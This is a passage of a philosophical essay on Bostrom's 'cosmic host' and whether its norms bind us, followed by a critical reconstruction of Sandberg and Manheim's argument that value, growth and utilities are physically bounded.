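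Another reply is to change the theory so that terrible commands aren't binding. Bostrom's idealisation might do this, if the host's members would give up their norm after correcting their mistakes. But he also thinks they may have corrected their mistakes already. He could require a moral norm to serve morality's function of harmonising social life, but a rule that lets the strong destroy the weak might still harmonise relations among the strong. Or he could say that only a kind host's norms are binding, but then he would need a standard of kindness that doesn't come from the host.

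The last reply accepts that the terrible act would be obligatory, because God's reasons are beyond us. This reply has some force. A calf may find vaccination cruel because it can't understand what the farmer is preventing. But the farmer is justified because the disease is bad for the calf, regardless of what farmers approve of. If the host is justified in a similar way, it has discovered something about morality that we have missed, and our reason to respect its norms is again the epistemic one.

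*What can we say about the cosmic host* raises a different problem for the constitutive ground, which is that Bostrom doesn't say how much the host overlaps with the wider set of technologically mature civilisations. If the host is only a small part of that set, its preferences have less claim to bind anyone morally. For example, civilisations that slept while the others formed a consensus might wake up and reject it. By Bostrom's reasoning, the highest norms should then be those of a community that includes the sleepers, and this community may not have any.

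The constitutive ground is therefore most plausible for norms like the rule of the road. A norm about living moons might be one of these if it only divides moons between civilisations that want to study them and those that want to use them. But if the norm is about whether the microbes themselves matter, the host's agreement doesn't seem able to settle it.

### Guests, passengers and immigrants

The derivative ground doesn't require the host to make anything right. It can be set out in three steps:

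1. People often have moral reason to respect other people's wishes or rules, even if they could safely ignore them.
2. Our relation to the cosmic host is similar in the ways that matter.
3. So we have moral reason to respect cosmic norms.

Bostrom supports the first premise with three examples. If everyone else in your sleeping compartment on a train has asked to keep the window open, you may have reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to get your way. If you visit someone's house, you may have reason to follow their rules, even if they seem odd and misguided. And if you are a new immigrant, you may have reason to obey the law, even if you think it mildly harmful, had no part in making it, and could break it undetected. He adds that consequentialists, deontologists and virtue ethicists can all accept reasons like these. That seems right, so the argument depends on the second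 premise.

Humans had no say in the cosmic norms, but this alone doesn't undermine the comparison, because the immigrant had no say in the law either. A more important difference is that she chose to come. She can also read the law, and she benefits from the order it maintains. Humans evolved where they are, and are more like a family on a remote island that a distant empire has drawn on its maps. The family never entered the empire and gets nothing from it, so it is hard to see why they should obey its laws. The comparison works better for the machines if they leave home and reach a galaxy where others have already made arrangements, because they will then be newcomers.

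Even a real immigrant's duty is open to dispute. According to *Raz's “Service Conception” of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought there was no general obligation to obey the law, and didn't base political obligation on community membership or on fairness to other members.

The house guest analogy fits best if we live in a simulation, because the simulators built the world we live in. But a guest accepts an invitation and can go home. Simulated people are more like children born in the house, who should follow reasonable rules about bedtime and noise. Parents owe their children more than a homeowner owes a guest, and nobody thinks parents may impose any rule they like because they paid for the house.

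The train analogy requires the least, since the passengers don't own the compartment and have no authority over you. Their wishes count because they will have to sleep there. A civilisation in another galaxy would never feel any effect of the mining, so it is more like a passenger who got off an hour ago and still wants the window open. Such wishes may count for something, as a dead person's wishes about her burial seem to, but surely for less than the wishes of someone still in the compartment.

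The passengers have also said what they want, whereas the makers of the machines would usually have to guess and could shut a window that everyone wanted open.

#### Authority without a voice

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. As Placani (2021) explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Raz holds that an authority is legitimate only if its subjects would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Acting on the right reasons must also matter more, in the case at hand, than deciding for oneself. And the subjects must be able to know that both conditions hold.

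Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member who wants the club to run well may do better to accept the ban than to work out her own policy on slides, since the board is better placed to judge. If the board has legitimate authority, its rule replaces her own reasons for and against slides rather than adding to them, because the board has already considered those reasons.

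A cosmic host might meet the first condition, since it probably knows far more than we do about the consequences of our actions. But Raz also holds that directives should mainly rest on reasons that already apply to the subjects, and a norm that reserved the nearest galaxies for the host's own projects would fail this test. The host may not meet the second condition either. Most people would rather choose a spouse themselves than have an expert choose a better one, and a civilisation might feel the same about its future.

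The makers can't satisfy the last condition. They don't know who belongs to the host, let alone whether following it would help them act on their own reasons. By Raz's test, then, the host has no legitimate authority over them, but it could acquire some over a successor that was able to find out both.

Placani thinks this last condition is hard for any authority to meet. She argues that even a subject who believes the other two hold has reason only to act as if the authority were legitimate, not to believe that it is. He may also be unable to compare the value of acting on better reasons with the value of deciding for himself. If she is right, the host's failure is less damaging, because governments may fail too.

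Other philosophers ask for more than Raz does. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, discusses Stephen Darwall's counterexample to the first condition, which is that we can do better by following an expert without giving the expert any authority over us. An amateur investor might do well to copy everything a brilliant fund manager does, but the manager couldn't complain if the investor stopped. *The Nature of Authority* holds that authorities guide people through "tellings", which tell them what to do. As far as we know, the host has never told us anything.

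These objections are strong against a duty to obey, but Bostrom says only that we would have reason to respect cosmic norms. A reason like the one in the train example may be enough for that. If the makers have some idea of what others in the cosmos want, they can give those wishes some weight alongside their own. This also deals with the case of the cruel host. The other passengers' liking for fresh air may give you a reason to leave the window open, but a wish to hurt somebody gives you no reason to help them do it.

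Respect of this kind doesn't depend on who is stronger. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who commented on both of Bostrom's drafts, has written a series of essays on how agents with different values should relate to one another. *Deep atheism and AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2024) refers to the possibility of "gentleness" towards animals, aliens and AI systems, some of which are weaker than we are and others of which may be much stronger. If the makers owe a distant civilisation consideration because it has wishes of its own, they also owe it to a weak civilisation, and a powerful civilisation owes it to the makers.

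### A host that knows better

The epistemic ground starts from a view of morality that Bostrom's own account of norms doesn't require:

1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants, agrees to or commands.
2. The host's members know far more than we do about nearly everything else.
3. So they probably know more than we do about morality.
4. So we should mostly defer to their moral opinions, as far as we can work them out.

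Bostrom asks why our species, with its idiosyncratic evolution and troubled history, should be better at finding moral truth than the average or most typical member of the cosmic host. It is fair to doubt that we are better, but both we and they may be bad at it.

To see what the host's opinion would be worth as evidence, let r be the probability that it condemns the mining if the mining is wrong, and s the probability that it condemns the mining if it is permissible. Then:

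odds after hearing the host = odds before × r/s

Suppose the makers think the mining is as likely to be wrong as not. If the host has a 90% chance of condemning the mining if it is wrong and a 30% chance if it isn't, the host's condemnation raises the probability that the mining is wrong to 75%. If both chances are 90%, the condemnation leaves the probability at 50%, because the host is equally likely to condemn the mining whether or not it is wrong. So the makers need to know whether the host's opinions follow the moral truth, and high general intelligence doesn't guarantee that they do.

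Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives a reason for doubt. Evolution has enormously influenced what people value. She asks realists, who believe in independent truths about value, how that influence relates to those truths. If there is no relation, evolution could have led us near them only by a remarkable coincidence. If realists say that our ancestors survived because they could detect the truths, their explanation has to compete with a simpler one. Parents who valued their children's lives left more descendants, whether or not those lives had any independent value.

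Bostrom uses our evolution to argue for deference, but Street's dilemma applies to any species that evolved. The host's members may value whatever helped their ancestors to reproduce. Intelligence would help them make those values consistent and pursue them effectively, but it wouldn't necessarily bring them closer to the truth. If the members are machines, their values came from their designers or from some training process, and a realist would again have to explain why that process led to the truth. Realists reject Street's argument, and if they can explain how humans came to know moral truths, the explanation might also cover the host, which would help Bostrom.

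Technical skill is weak evidence of moral insight, because a civilisation needs a correct theory of propulsion to settle galaxies but not a correct theory of suffering. Some countries on Earth have led the world in science while committing atrocities. *What can we say about the cosmic host* adds that we might find aliens who are superbly adapted to their worlds but lack certain moral concepts. It also reports the astronomer Milan Ćirković's suggestion that consciousness may fade in civilisations that no longer encounter surprises. If this had happened to the host's members, they might judge pain poorly because they could not feel it.

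Still, many moral errors rest on factual ones. People once defended cruelty to animals by saying that animals couldn't feel it, and a host that understood nervous systems wouldn't make that mistake. So the makers have reason to trust the host's moral opinions when the disagreement depends on facts, such as whether anything on the moon can suffer. They have much less reason to trust its opinion on whether a microbe that can't suffer matters anyway.

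Some people would distrust the host more deeply. Carlsmith uses the term "deep atheism" for a fundamental mistrust of Nature and of bare intelligence, and takes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as its model. A deep atheist would not trust an older and cleverer civilisation to be a better one. Carlsmith sympathises with much of this and is sceptical of moral realism himself, so he would probably resist the first premise too. But he also worries that such mistrust can lead people to seek extreme control over the universe, and he devotes much of the series to problems with that urge. Someone who shared both concerns might refuse to defer to the host without wanting humanity's values to fill every galaxy.

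#### Taking a stranger's word for it

People take experts' word about medicine all the time, but many philosophers find it odd to do so about morality. Someone who gives up meat only because a wise friend told her that eating it is wrong does the right thing if the friend is correct. But she can't explain why it is right, and she may not know whether to give up eggs too. Moral experts are also hard to identify. We can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but to check a moral expert we have to use our own moral judgment, which the expert is supposed to improve on.

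Defenders of moral deference reply that the stakes can matter more than understanding. If the makers would otherwise destroy something of great value, it is better for them to stop for someone else's reasons than not to stop at all. That seems right when they have an adviser to ask, but their larger difficulty is that they have heard nothing from the host.

If the makers can only guess at the host's opinion, the evidence is much weaker. Suppose the host's condemnation would raise the probability that the mining is wrong from 50% to 75%, as above, but the makers guess its opinion correctly only 60% of the time. Guessing that it condemns the mining should then raise the probability to only about 56%. If they base their guess on their own moral views, the probability shouldn't rise at all, because they would be counting the same evidence twice.

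Bostrom acknowledges that, without direct communication, our own moral thinking may seem to be our only guide to the host's. He replies that imagining another point of view can still be useful. A person in a dispute may see it more clearly by asking how a disinterested observer would see it, and humans could ask what moral views creatures with a different evolutionary history might reach. This is sensible advice, but it would be just as useful if neither the observer nor the host existed.

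In his earlier draft, Bostrom considers a similar method, asking what a paragon of virtue would do. Its great advantage is that a paragon would choose something in almost any situation, even where many moral theories give no answer. But he notes that we may find it hard to tell what she would choose unless she is alive, has time for our questions and can understand our situation. We would have the same difficulty with a silent host, because it would not answer our questions.

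We could also keep our options open until the host contacts us or we know nearly as much as it does. For the makers, this would mean leaving the moon alone for now, since they could mine it later but could never restore it once mined. But Bostrom cautions that cosmic norms may require something of us now. He adds that waiting helps the host only if our descendants are disposed to follow its norms once they learn them, so our present choices about their character may matter a great deal to the host.

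Even certain knowledge of the norms might not settle what to do. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, criticises a realist account of value, arguing that someone who knows the normative facts may still have to decide whether to consult them. If so, the host could tell the makers that the mining was wrong, and they could believe it and still have to decide what to do.

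### Rewards from rival hosts

The prudential argument avoids all these questions about the nature of morality:

1. Our interests may depend, directly or indirectly, on whether we follow cosmic norms.
2. We have prudential reason to act in ways that serve our interests.
3. So we have prudential reason to follow cosmic norms.

Simulators could affect the makers' interests. So could civilisations that the makers' machines meet later, and distant civilisations that only predict what they will do.

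The conclusion follows easily if there is one host with one set of norms. But we don't know which host exists, and different hosts might want opposite things. Suppose one possible host would reward the makers for sparing the moon, with a benefit worth V to them. Another wants newcomers to put every moon to use, and would punish them for sparing it, at an equal cost of V. Let p be the probability that the first host exists and acts this way, q the same probability for the second, and c what the makers lose by not mining. The expected value of sparing the moon, compared with mining it, is:

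pV − qV − c = (p − q)V − c

Only the difference between p and q matters. If both are 30%, the makers lose c by sparing the moon, just as they would if both were zero. So being sure that some host exists, however sure we are, does not by itself give us a prudential reason to do anything.

If V is 1,000 and c is 5, sparing the moon is worthwhile only if p exceeds q by more than half a percentage point. If p is 2% and q is 1%, the makers gain 5 on average. If p is 1% and q is 2%, they lose 15 on average. Nobody can estimate the wishes of unknown civilisations to within a percentage point, so the makers may not even know whether p − q is positive. Critics of Pascal's wager have made the same objection, arguing that a god who rewards belief might have a rival who punishes it.

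*What can we say about the cosmic host* describes several kinds of civilisation. Some expand and want others to cooperate, some don't care what happens elsewhere, and others hide because they expect meetings between civilisations to end in conflict. Those that hide might regard even a friendly broadcast from Earth as a threat. If an act pleases one kind and alarms another, we would need to know how common each kind is.

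Bostrom's first answer is that even enemies may favour a common norm. He suggests that a newcomer could help, much as outsiders in human wars provide humanitarian aid, promote the laws of armed conflict and propose settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. He warns that clumsy meddling can do harm and drag the meddler into the war. This answer makes q small for acts such as keeping agreements, because even enemies can gain from a neighbour who keeps them. It does less to reduce q for the moon, because if the hosts are fighting about how to treat living moons, they may both want a settlement, but we can't tell which one they would reach.

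Bostrom's other answer is that a modest amount of cooperation takes little effort. In the 2022 draft, he says that one good reason to rescue a bumblebee that has strayed into your house is "to play C with the great unknown", where C is the cooperative move in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He doesn't think this commits you to estimating the value of a bee's life, multiplying it by the number of bees you could save and devoting yourself to saving them. He thinks cosmic cooperation is worth some effort if it has even a small chance of working.

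If rescuing the bee takes almost no effort, p has to exceed q by only a tiny amount to justify the rescue, but it still has to exceed it. Even an effortless rescue has no expected benefit if punishment is as likely as reward, and it has an expected loss if punishment is more likely.

So Bostrom needs a reason to think that more hosts reward kindness to the weak than punish it. One possible reason is the uncertainty that might also lead simulators to treat simulated people well. A civilisation that might itself be at another's mercy has an interest in a general practice of sparing the weak, while few would have an interest in a practice of harming them. Bostrom also says that a future with no concern for the vulnerable seems much bleaker than one with some, and hopes that a modest amount would be enough for all lesser beings. This makes it plausible that p exceeds q for kindness in general,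 but it helps less with particular cases, since rival hosts may disagree about whether microbes count among the weak or are just part of the moon.

Bostrom notes that some prudential reasons for following moral norms may disappear as a civilisation learns more. If our descendants discovered that they weren't in a simulation and had no stronger neighbours, they would have less to gain from sparing the weak. He compares our present position to a "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose without knowing their own circumstances. Even selfish people then have reason to choose fairly. A moral being might therefore prefer us to make some of our choices now.

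Complying for the sake of a reward could itself be a mistake. Bostrom suggests that others may scrutinise how we reached a decision as well as what we decided, and that "Game theory may be morally suspect." Cosmic norms may also require newcomers to care about them for their own sake, as he thinks human norms may require people to do. If so, makers who spared the moon because they had calculated that p was greater than q would still be breaking a norm.

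The size of V creates a final difficulty. In his open question about infinities, Bostrom also asks about "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger promises a reward so vast that even a negligible chance of it seems to outweigh everything else. If V were 10³⁰, a difference of one part in 10²⁰ between p and q would outweigh any ordinary loss from sparing the moon or from mining it. If V were infinite, with p and q both above zero, the makers would have to subtract one infinity from another, and the answer would be undefined.

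## The upper limit of value

The makers' calculation broke down because a host's reward might be infinite. Sandberg and Manheim's argument in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (2021) would remove this problem, unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. They begin with economic growth, where the limit is easiest to see, then turn to all kinds of value. The preprint seems to be the only written version, but both men also presented the argument in a recorded Foresight Institute talk, *The Upper Limit to Value*.

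### Two per cent a year

If the world economy grows by 2% a year for 100,000 years, its output rises by a factor of about 10⁸⁶⁰. World output is now about $100 trillion (10¹⁴ dollars) a year, so it would reach about 10⁸⁷⁴ dollars a year. These dollars have constant purchasing power, so the value people get from that output would have to rise by the same factor. In that time, nothing that leaves Earth can travel more than 100,000 light years, roughly the width of the Milky Way. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is more than 2 million light years away.

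Sandberg and Manheim ask how much the Milky Way could be worth, and what annual return this would represent on everything humanity could invest today. For the investment, they use the present value of world output at its current level. An income of Y a year for ever, discounted at a rate r, is worth Y/r now, so $100 trillion a year at 2% is worth $5 quadrillion. They give $50 quadrillion, which is ten times too much. If K is the investment and W is what it has become after T years, the annual return is:

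(W/K)^(1/T) − 1

Sandberg and Manheim first imagine turning the galaxy's mass, 3 × 10⁴² kilograms, into plutonium at $5.24 a milligram. They then imagine turning it into about 4 × 10⁴⁰ people weighing 70 kilograms each, who need no air or food and start work at once. Each person produces $1 million a year, then as much as the whole world produces now, and finally a googol dollars (10¹⁰⁰). In the last version, they also shorten the period to 60,000 years, the least time it would take to reach the far side of the galaxy.

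| The galaxy becomes | Total value | Annual return, as printed | Annual return on $5 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | $1.5 × 10⁴⁹ | 0.075% | 0.077% |
| People producing $1 million a year | $4 × 10⁵¹ | 0.08% | 0.083% |
| People producing $100 trillion a year | $4 × 10⁵⁹ | 0.1% | 0.10% |
| People producing a googol dollars a year | $4 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 0.3% | 0.30% |
| The same, within 60,000 years | $3 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 0.51% | 0.50% |

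The mistake in the investment hardly matters, because a factor of ten spread over 100,000 years adds only about 0.002 percentage points to the annual rate. The 0.51% also seems slightly wrong, since the calculation gives about 0.50% with either investment.

The estimates are generous in other ways. Only about 6.5% of the mass is ordinary matter, and nobody knows how to turn the rest into plutonium or people. The total also includes everything within 652,000 light years, much of which is too far away to reach. Even so, an economy growing at 2% a year would exceed the yearly output of the googol-dollar people in less than 15,000 years.

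The googol is arbitrary. Sandberg and Manheim chose it to look absurdly high, and nothing in physics prevents a person from producing more value than that. Karnofsky discusses a similar objection in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He had argued that 8,200 more years of growth at today's rate would require several economies the size of today's for every atom. Some readers thought this was obviously impossible, but others replied that people could keep improving the quality of life through creativity without using ever more material. Sandberg and Manheim agree that people can organise matter into ever better forms, so they need a further reason to think that the improvement must stop.

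### Growth with the cube of time

The limit on resources is firmer than the limit on what people do with them. A civilisation that expands in every direction at nearly the speed of light for t years fills a sphere of radius ct. If ρ is the average density of matter, the mass inside is at most:

(4π/3)c³ρt³

Doubling the time multiplies this mass by eight, but the yearly growth rate of t³ is only about 3/t, which falls below 2% after 150 years. By the year 100,000 it is 0.003%. Over much longer periods, the expansion of space slows the growth further.

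Sandberg and Manheim say that long-run economic growth is inescapably polynomial, meaning that it can't outpace some fixed power of time. This follows only if the value of a kilogram of matter has a ceiling. In their appendix, they consider a case without one, in which value is simply the largest number a civilisation can store. Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states the memory can hold, so value would grow exponentially with the amount of memory. They doubt that anyone thinks of value this way, except perhaps a misaligned AI that fills the galaxy with a register for its own score. Still, they call the form of growth a critical moral question and don't settle it, though value has an upper limit whether growth is polynomial or exponential.

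Growth may run into limits on Earth much sooner. According to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, if energy use kept growing, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years, whatever the source of the energy. But *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* presents a model in which waste heat either stops growth within a few hundred years or never does, depending on which plausible parameters one chooses. Sandberg and Manheim's limit doesn't depend on this dispute, since it also applies to a civilisation that has left Earth.

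### The size of the accessible universe

A signal sent now can ultimately reach galaxies whose present distance from us is less than:

χ = c ∫ dt/a(t)

The integral runs from now to the end of time, and a(t) is the size of space compared with today. As a(t) grows, each further year of travel adds less to the total. If space expanded in proportion to t^(2/3), as it would if matter dominated, the integral would be infinite, and a traveller could reach any galaxy given enough time. If the expansion is exponential, as it eventually will be under the standard model of cosmology, the integral is finite. The outcome depends on w, the ratio of pressure to energy density in whatever dominates the universe. The integral is finite if w stays below −1/3. Dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, has a w of −1 in the standard model.

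Sandberg and Manheim put the edge 14.5 billion light years away, but Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates 16.5 billion. Their figure is very close to the distance at which galaxies recede from us at the speed of light, 14.4 billion light years, which may explain the difference. Ord points out that this distance has no special importance for what can affect what.

His radius gives a volume nearly 50% larger than theirs, containing about 20 billion galaxies. This is less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe, and *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already too far away to reach. A civilisation whose ships averaged a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as light could.

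When Sandberg and Manheim wrote, nobody had evidence of w changing over time. Since then, as *ΛCDM* (2025) describes, the DESI collaboration has measured more than 20 million galaxies and, by combining the results with other data, found evidence of changing dark energy at 3 to 4 standard deviations. Physicists usually want 5 before they claim a discovery. In the best-fitting model, w eventually becomes positive, which would remove the edge. But this model extrapolates a simple formula far beyond the data, and it would place us at a very special time, shortly after dark energy suddenly appeared and then disappeared.

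The evidence since then has been mixed. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) cites a newer result that shifted some of the evidence back towards constant dark energy. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey don't quite fit the standard model. Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) mentions a remote possibility that the universe will stop expanding and collapse.

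If the universe collapsed, time would end and the total would stay finite. If dark energy faded without a collapse, there might be no fixed limit to how far a civilisation could expand, but it would still have reached only a finite region at any given date. It could gain unlimited resources only by lasting for ever, which would require several other parts of current physics to be wrong.

#### How much a region can store

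Even a small region might matter without limit if people could store unlimited information in it. Physicists think they can't, because packing in more information eventually takes so much energy that the region collapses into a black hole. Jacob Bekenstein proposed this limit for a sphere of radius R containing energy E:

I ≤ 2πRE/ħc

Here I is the amount of information and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. From this, Sandberg and Manheim calculate 2.5 × 10¹⁰⁶ bits for the Milky Way and 8.3 × 10¹²¹ for the accessible universe. Using Ord's radius would raise the second figure to about 1.4 × 10¹²².

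In their main text, however, they put the Milky Way's storage capacity at 10¹³⁴ bits. They appear to have multiplied the most that a cubic centimetre can hold, 10⁶⁶ bits, by the 10⁶⁸ cubic centimetres in the galaxy. But the 10⁶⁶ comes from a limit that grows with a region's surface area, so it can't be scaled up by volume. The appendix's figure is better. The argument works with any finite number, and even under the smaller one, the galaxy could store a number with more than 10¹⁰⁵ digits.

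Time is also limited. If current theories are right, protons will eventually decay and black holes will evaporate, leaving isolated particles that can't support life or computation. A system with average energy E also needs at least πħ/2E to move to a fully distinguishable state, which allows about 6 × 10³³ changes a second for each joule of energy. A system with finite energy can therefore go through only finitely many changes in the time available.

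### A ranking with finitely many steps

The general argument runs as follows:

1. The accessible universe has only finitely many distinguishable states, and can pass through only finitely many of them in the time available.
2. So there are only finitely many possible futures for a decision to choose between.
3. Value matters to a decision only through comparisons between these futures.
4. A ranking of finitely many futures has finitely many steps from the worst to the best.

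A memory of three bits has eight states, so any ranking of those states has at most seven steps. A memory of N bits allows at most 2ᴺ − 1 steps.

The limit applies even to improvements that require no more material. People can rearrange the same atoms into something better many times, but they will eventually run out of arrangements. The number of arrangements is far too large for this limit to constrain anyone soon, so we can't use the argument to predict when that will happen.

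Philosophically, the argument depends most on Sandberg and Manheim's third premise, that "value" has no meaning apart from a comparison or a decision. A moral realist might object that a moon full of life has its value whether or not anybody compares it with anything. Sandberg and Manheim reply that the makers of the self-copying machines could act on that value only by representing it, or an estimate of it, in brains and computers that have finitely many states.

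They also consider people who think some goods are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. Such people have several partial rankings instead of one complete ranking, but each still has finitely many steps. Adding up value across individuals doesn't produce an infinity either. Anyone who can have a good or bad life needs some mass, so there can be only finitely many of them.

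A limit on the number of steps doesn't limit their size, though. We could label the eight states of the small memory from 0 to 7, or change the top label from 7 to a googol. Both sets of labels lead to the same choices when we know which outcome each choice will produce. The name "the upper limit of value" is therefore slightly misleading, because the argument so far doesn't give a number that value can't exceed.

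### Why gambles need sizes

The size of the steps matters once outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the makers rank three outcomes from worst to best, and must choose between the middle one for certain and a coin toss between the other two. They can't decide from the ranking alone, because different utilities can produce the same ranking. If the utilities are 0, 1 and 3, the coin toss has an expected utility of 1.5 and they should take it. If they are 0, 1 and 1.5, its expected utility is 0.75 and they should refuse it.

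Expected-utility calculations need cardinal utilities, which are numbers that show how much better one outcome is than another. Their zero and unit are arbitrary, so adding 17 to every utility, or doubling all of them, changes no decision. But the ratios of the differences between utilities matter. Someone who prefers a 1% chance of A to the certainty of B must value A more than 100 times as much as B, if having neither counts as zero.

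This could bring back infinite value, because if she would take any chance of A, however small, over the certainty of B, no finite utility for A is high enough. Sandberg and Manheim therefore argue that some probabilities are too small to use in a decision.

Sandberg and Manheim imagine Robert, who turns down a certain $1 for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of $100 billion. If he won, he could hardly believe it, because his bank statement might be forged or mistaken, and checking it twice would tell him little more than checking it once. Even if all the evidence he could gather favoured a win by 10⁵⁰ to 1, the initial odds of 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 against would only fall to 10⁵⁰ to 1 against. It seems absurd to them that a rational person would give up a certain gain for something he could never believe had happened.

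The example is less convincing than it looks. Any exact sequence of 333 coin tosses also has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, yet someone who watched the tosses and wrote them down would readily believe the result. Evidence for a very improbable event can be much stronger than 10⁵⁰ to 1. But their general limit allows for this. They suggest that no evidence can be stronger than the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe to 1, or about e^(10¹²³) to 1. If a probability is too low for even this evidence to overcome, they say, it means nothing for decisions.

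If ε is the smallest usable probability, a finite utility somewhat above 1/ε is enough for even the most determined gambler. Unlike the limits on matter and information, this step doesn't follow from physics alone. It also requires a principle about rational belief, which someone could reject without questioning any of the physics.

### Goods that outrank all others

Under a lexicographic preference, no amount of one good makes up for any loss of another. The term refers to the order of words in a dictionary, where everything beginning with A comes before anything beginning with B. Some people feel that no number of blueberries makes up for the loss of a human life, and it is natural to say that they value a life infinitely more.

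Sandberg and Manheim show that finite numbers can do the same job. Suppose any amount of A outranks every amount of B, and any amount of B outranks every amount of C. The universe has room for at most M units of each. If N_A, N_B and N_C are the numbers of units in an outcome, they define its utility as:

U = N_C + N_B(M + 1) + N_A(M² + 1)

The weight on B is right. The most C that could exist is worth M, which is one less than a single unit of B. But the weight on A is too small. If M is 10, one unit of A is worth 101, while ten units of B and ten of C are worth 110 + 10 = 120. Anyone who followed the formula would give up A for the other two, which is what the preference forbids. In general, the lower goods can be worth as much as:

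M + M(M + 1) = (M + 1)² − 1

So A needs a weight of (M + 1)², which is 121 in the example.

The corrected formula works like ordinary numerals. If M is 9, the weights are 1, 10 and 100, and one hundred is more than nine tens and nine units combined. With n goods, the weights continue through higher powers of M + 1, and the total can't exceed (M + 1)ⁿ − 1. The preprint's bound for this case, 2 × Mⁿ⁺¹, is also slightly wrong, since it fails for 32 or more goods when M is 10. These corrections don't change the result that some set of finite weights reproduces the ranking exactly, as long as there are finitely many goods and a finite amount of each.

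The numbers can be smaller than one might expect. The mass of the Milky Way would make about 2 × 10⁴³ bananas, or 6 × 10⁴⁵ blueberries at half a gram each. If a human life outranks any number of bananas, and a banana outranks any number of blueberries, a life has to be worth only about 10⁸⁹ blueberries, which is less than a googol.

Gambles are a problem here too. With M at 10, a unit of B is worth 11 and a unit of C is worth 1, so a 1% chance of a unit of B is worth only 0.11, and the formula ranks it below a guaranteed unit of C. But someone who thought that no amount of C could make up for losing any B might well prefer the chance of B. To represent her preference, we have to increase the weight on B. If probabilities come in steps of ε, the weight must be above M/ε, which is 10,000 for steps of one in a thousand. If there is no smallest step, no finite weight is large enough. The finite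 treatment of these preferences therefore depends on the same lower limit for probabilities as before.

People who reject that limit can turn to *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, which uses a number system that includes infinite numbers to develop a theory of choice in which some outcomes are infinitely preferable to others. Infinite utilities are therefore not incoherent in themselves. Sandberg and Manheim have a good case that choices among finitely many certain outcomes never require infinite utilities, but their case is weaker for choices among gambles.

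The weights also have a practical drawback, which is that they depend on M. If we had set M using a radius of 14.5 billion light years and then accepted Ord's 16.5 billion, we would have to raise M by nearly half and recalculate every weight above the lowest. Otherwise, enough blueberries might outweigh a life. It is odd for the relative value of lives and blueberries to depend on the size of the accessible universe, but the weights only represent our preference, which hasn't changed.

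### What slow growth does to discounting

Economists usually value a benefit less the later it comes. At a discount rate r, a dollar received in t years is worth 1/(1 + r)ᵗ dollars now. Over cosmic periods, discounting makes almost everything worthless today. At a 2% rate, all the value produced by the googol-dollar people would be worth about 4 × 10⁻⁷¹⁵ dollars today if it were received in 100,000 years.

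One reason for discounting future benefits is that we could invest the money instead. If we can turn $1 into $2 over 35 years, a benefit of $2 in 35 years is worth no more than $1 now. Sandberg and Manheim point out that this reason holds only if the investment keeps growing. If no investment can average more than about 0.5% a year for tens of thousands of years, investment returns can't justify a 2% discount rate over that period.

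The exact rate is uncertain because it depends on an assumption about how much a person could produce. Even so, 2% looks far too high over such a long period. The argument changes nothing for a benefit that comes in 50 years, since investments may well grow at 2% until then. Sandberg and Manheim acknowledge that it applies only to periods longer than most longtermist policy considers.

This argument also has little force against other reasons for discounting. If we discount the future because humanity may not survive to enjoy it, slow growth doesn't make survival more likely. But Sandberg and Manheim think the argument strengthens another by the economist Martin Weitzman, which applies much sooner. Suppose the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. A dollar in 1,000 years is then worth about 5 × 10⁻⁵ dollars today at 1%, or about 10⁻¹³ dollars at 3%. The average comes almost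 entirely from the first value and corresponds to a single rate of about 1.07%, not 2%. The lower rate matters more as the period gets longer, so any new reason to take low rates seriously can have a large effect.

Economists also discount because an endless stream of benefits could otherwise add up to infinity. A finite future removes this reason. It may not be a good reason even if the future is infinite, since *Evaluating the Infinite* offers a way to compare infinite totals without discounting.

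### The hinge of history

Derek Parfit claimed that we live at the "hinge of history", a time when decisions have an unusually large influence on the future. Sandberg and Manheim suggest that the limit on growth offers a new argument that such a time exists. Exponential growth must eventually give way to slower growth. If the kind of growth a civilisation chooses during its fast phase shapes its future in ways that later choices can't, then that phase is a kind of hinge.

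The transition could be thousands of years away, since growth of 2% a year could in principle last that long before it reached the limits of the galaxy. But if output doubled every year, it would equal that of the googol-dollar people in about 420 years, by which time a civilisation could have reached only stars within 420 light years. So these limits allow a sudden burst of growth, such as some people expect from advanced AI, but they rule out a long one. Karnofsky drew a similar conclusion in *This Can't Go On*, where he first made his argument about atoms. He thinks we should be ready for growth to stagnate, accelerate until it hits its limits, or collapse.

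Fast growth is rare in the long run, but that doesn't by itself make decisions made during it especially influential. Once growth had slowed, people might spend thousands of years on what MacAskill calls a long reflection, and then change course completely. Sandberg and Manheim accept this, and say we would need a separate reason to think the early decisions were irreversible. A civilisation might lock in its values, for example, or destroy itself. The makers of the self-copying machines have such a reason however fast their economy is growing, because they can't call the machines back after launch.

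## Whether value beyond our reach should affect our choices

The limit on value covers everything the makers' machines could ever affect, but the members of Bostrom's cosmic host may all live beyond those machines' reach. If value beyond that reach doesn't matter to a decision, the makers seem free to ignore the host. If it does, the total value may be infinite, which would leave the makers without the finite totals they need to compare their plans.

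### Infinitarian paralysis

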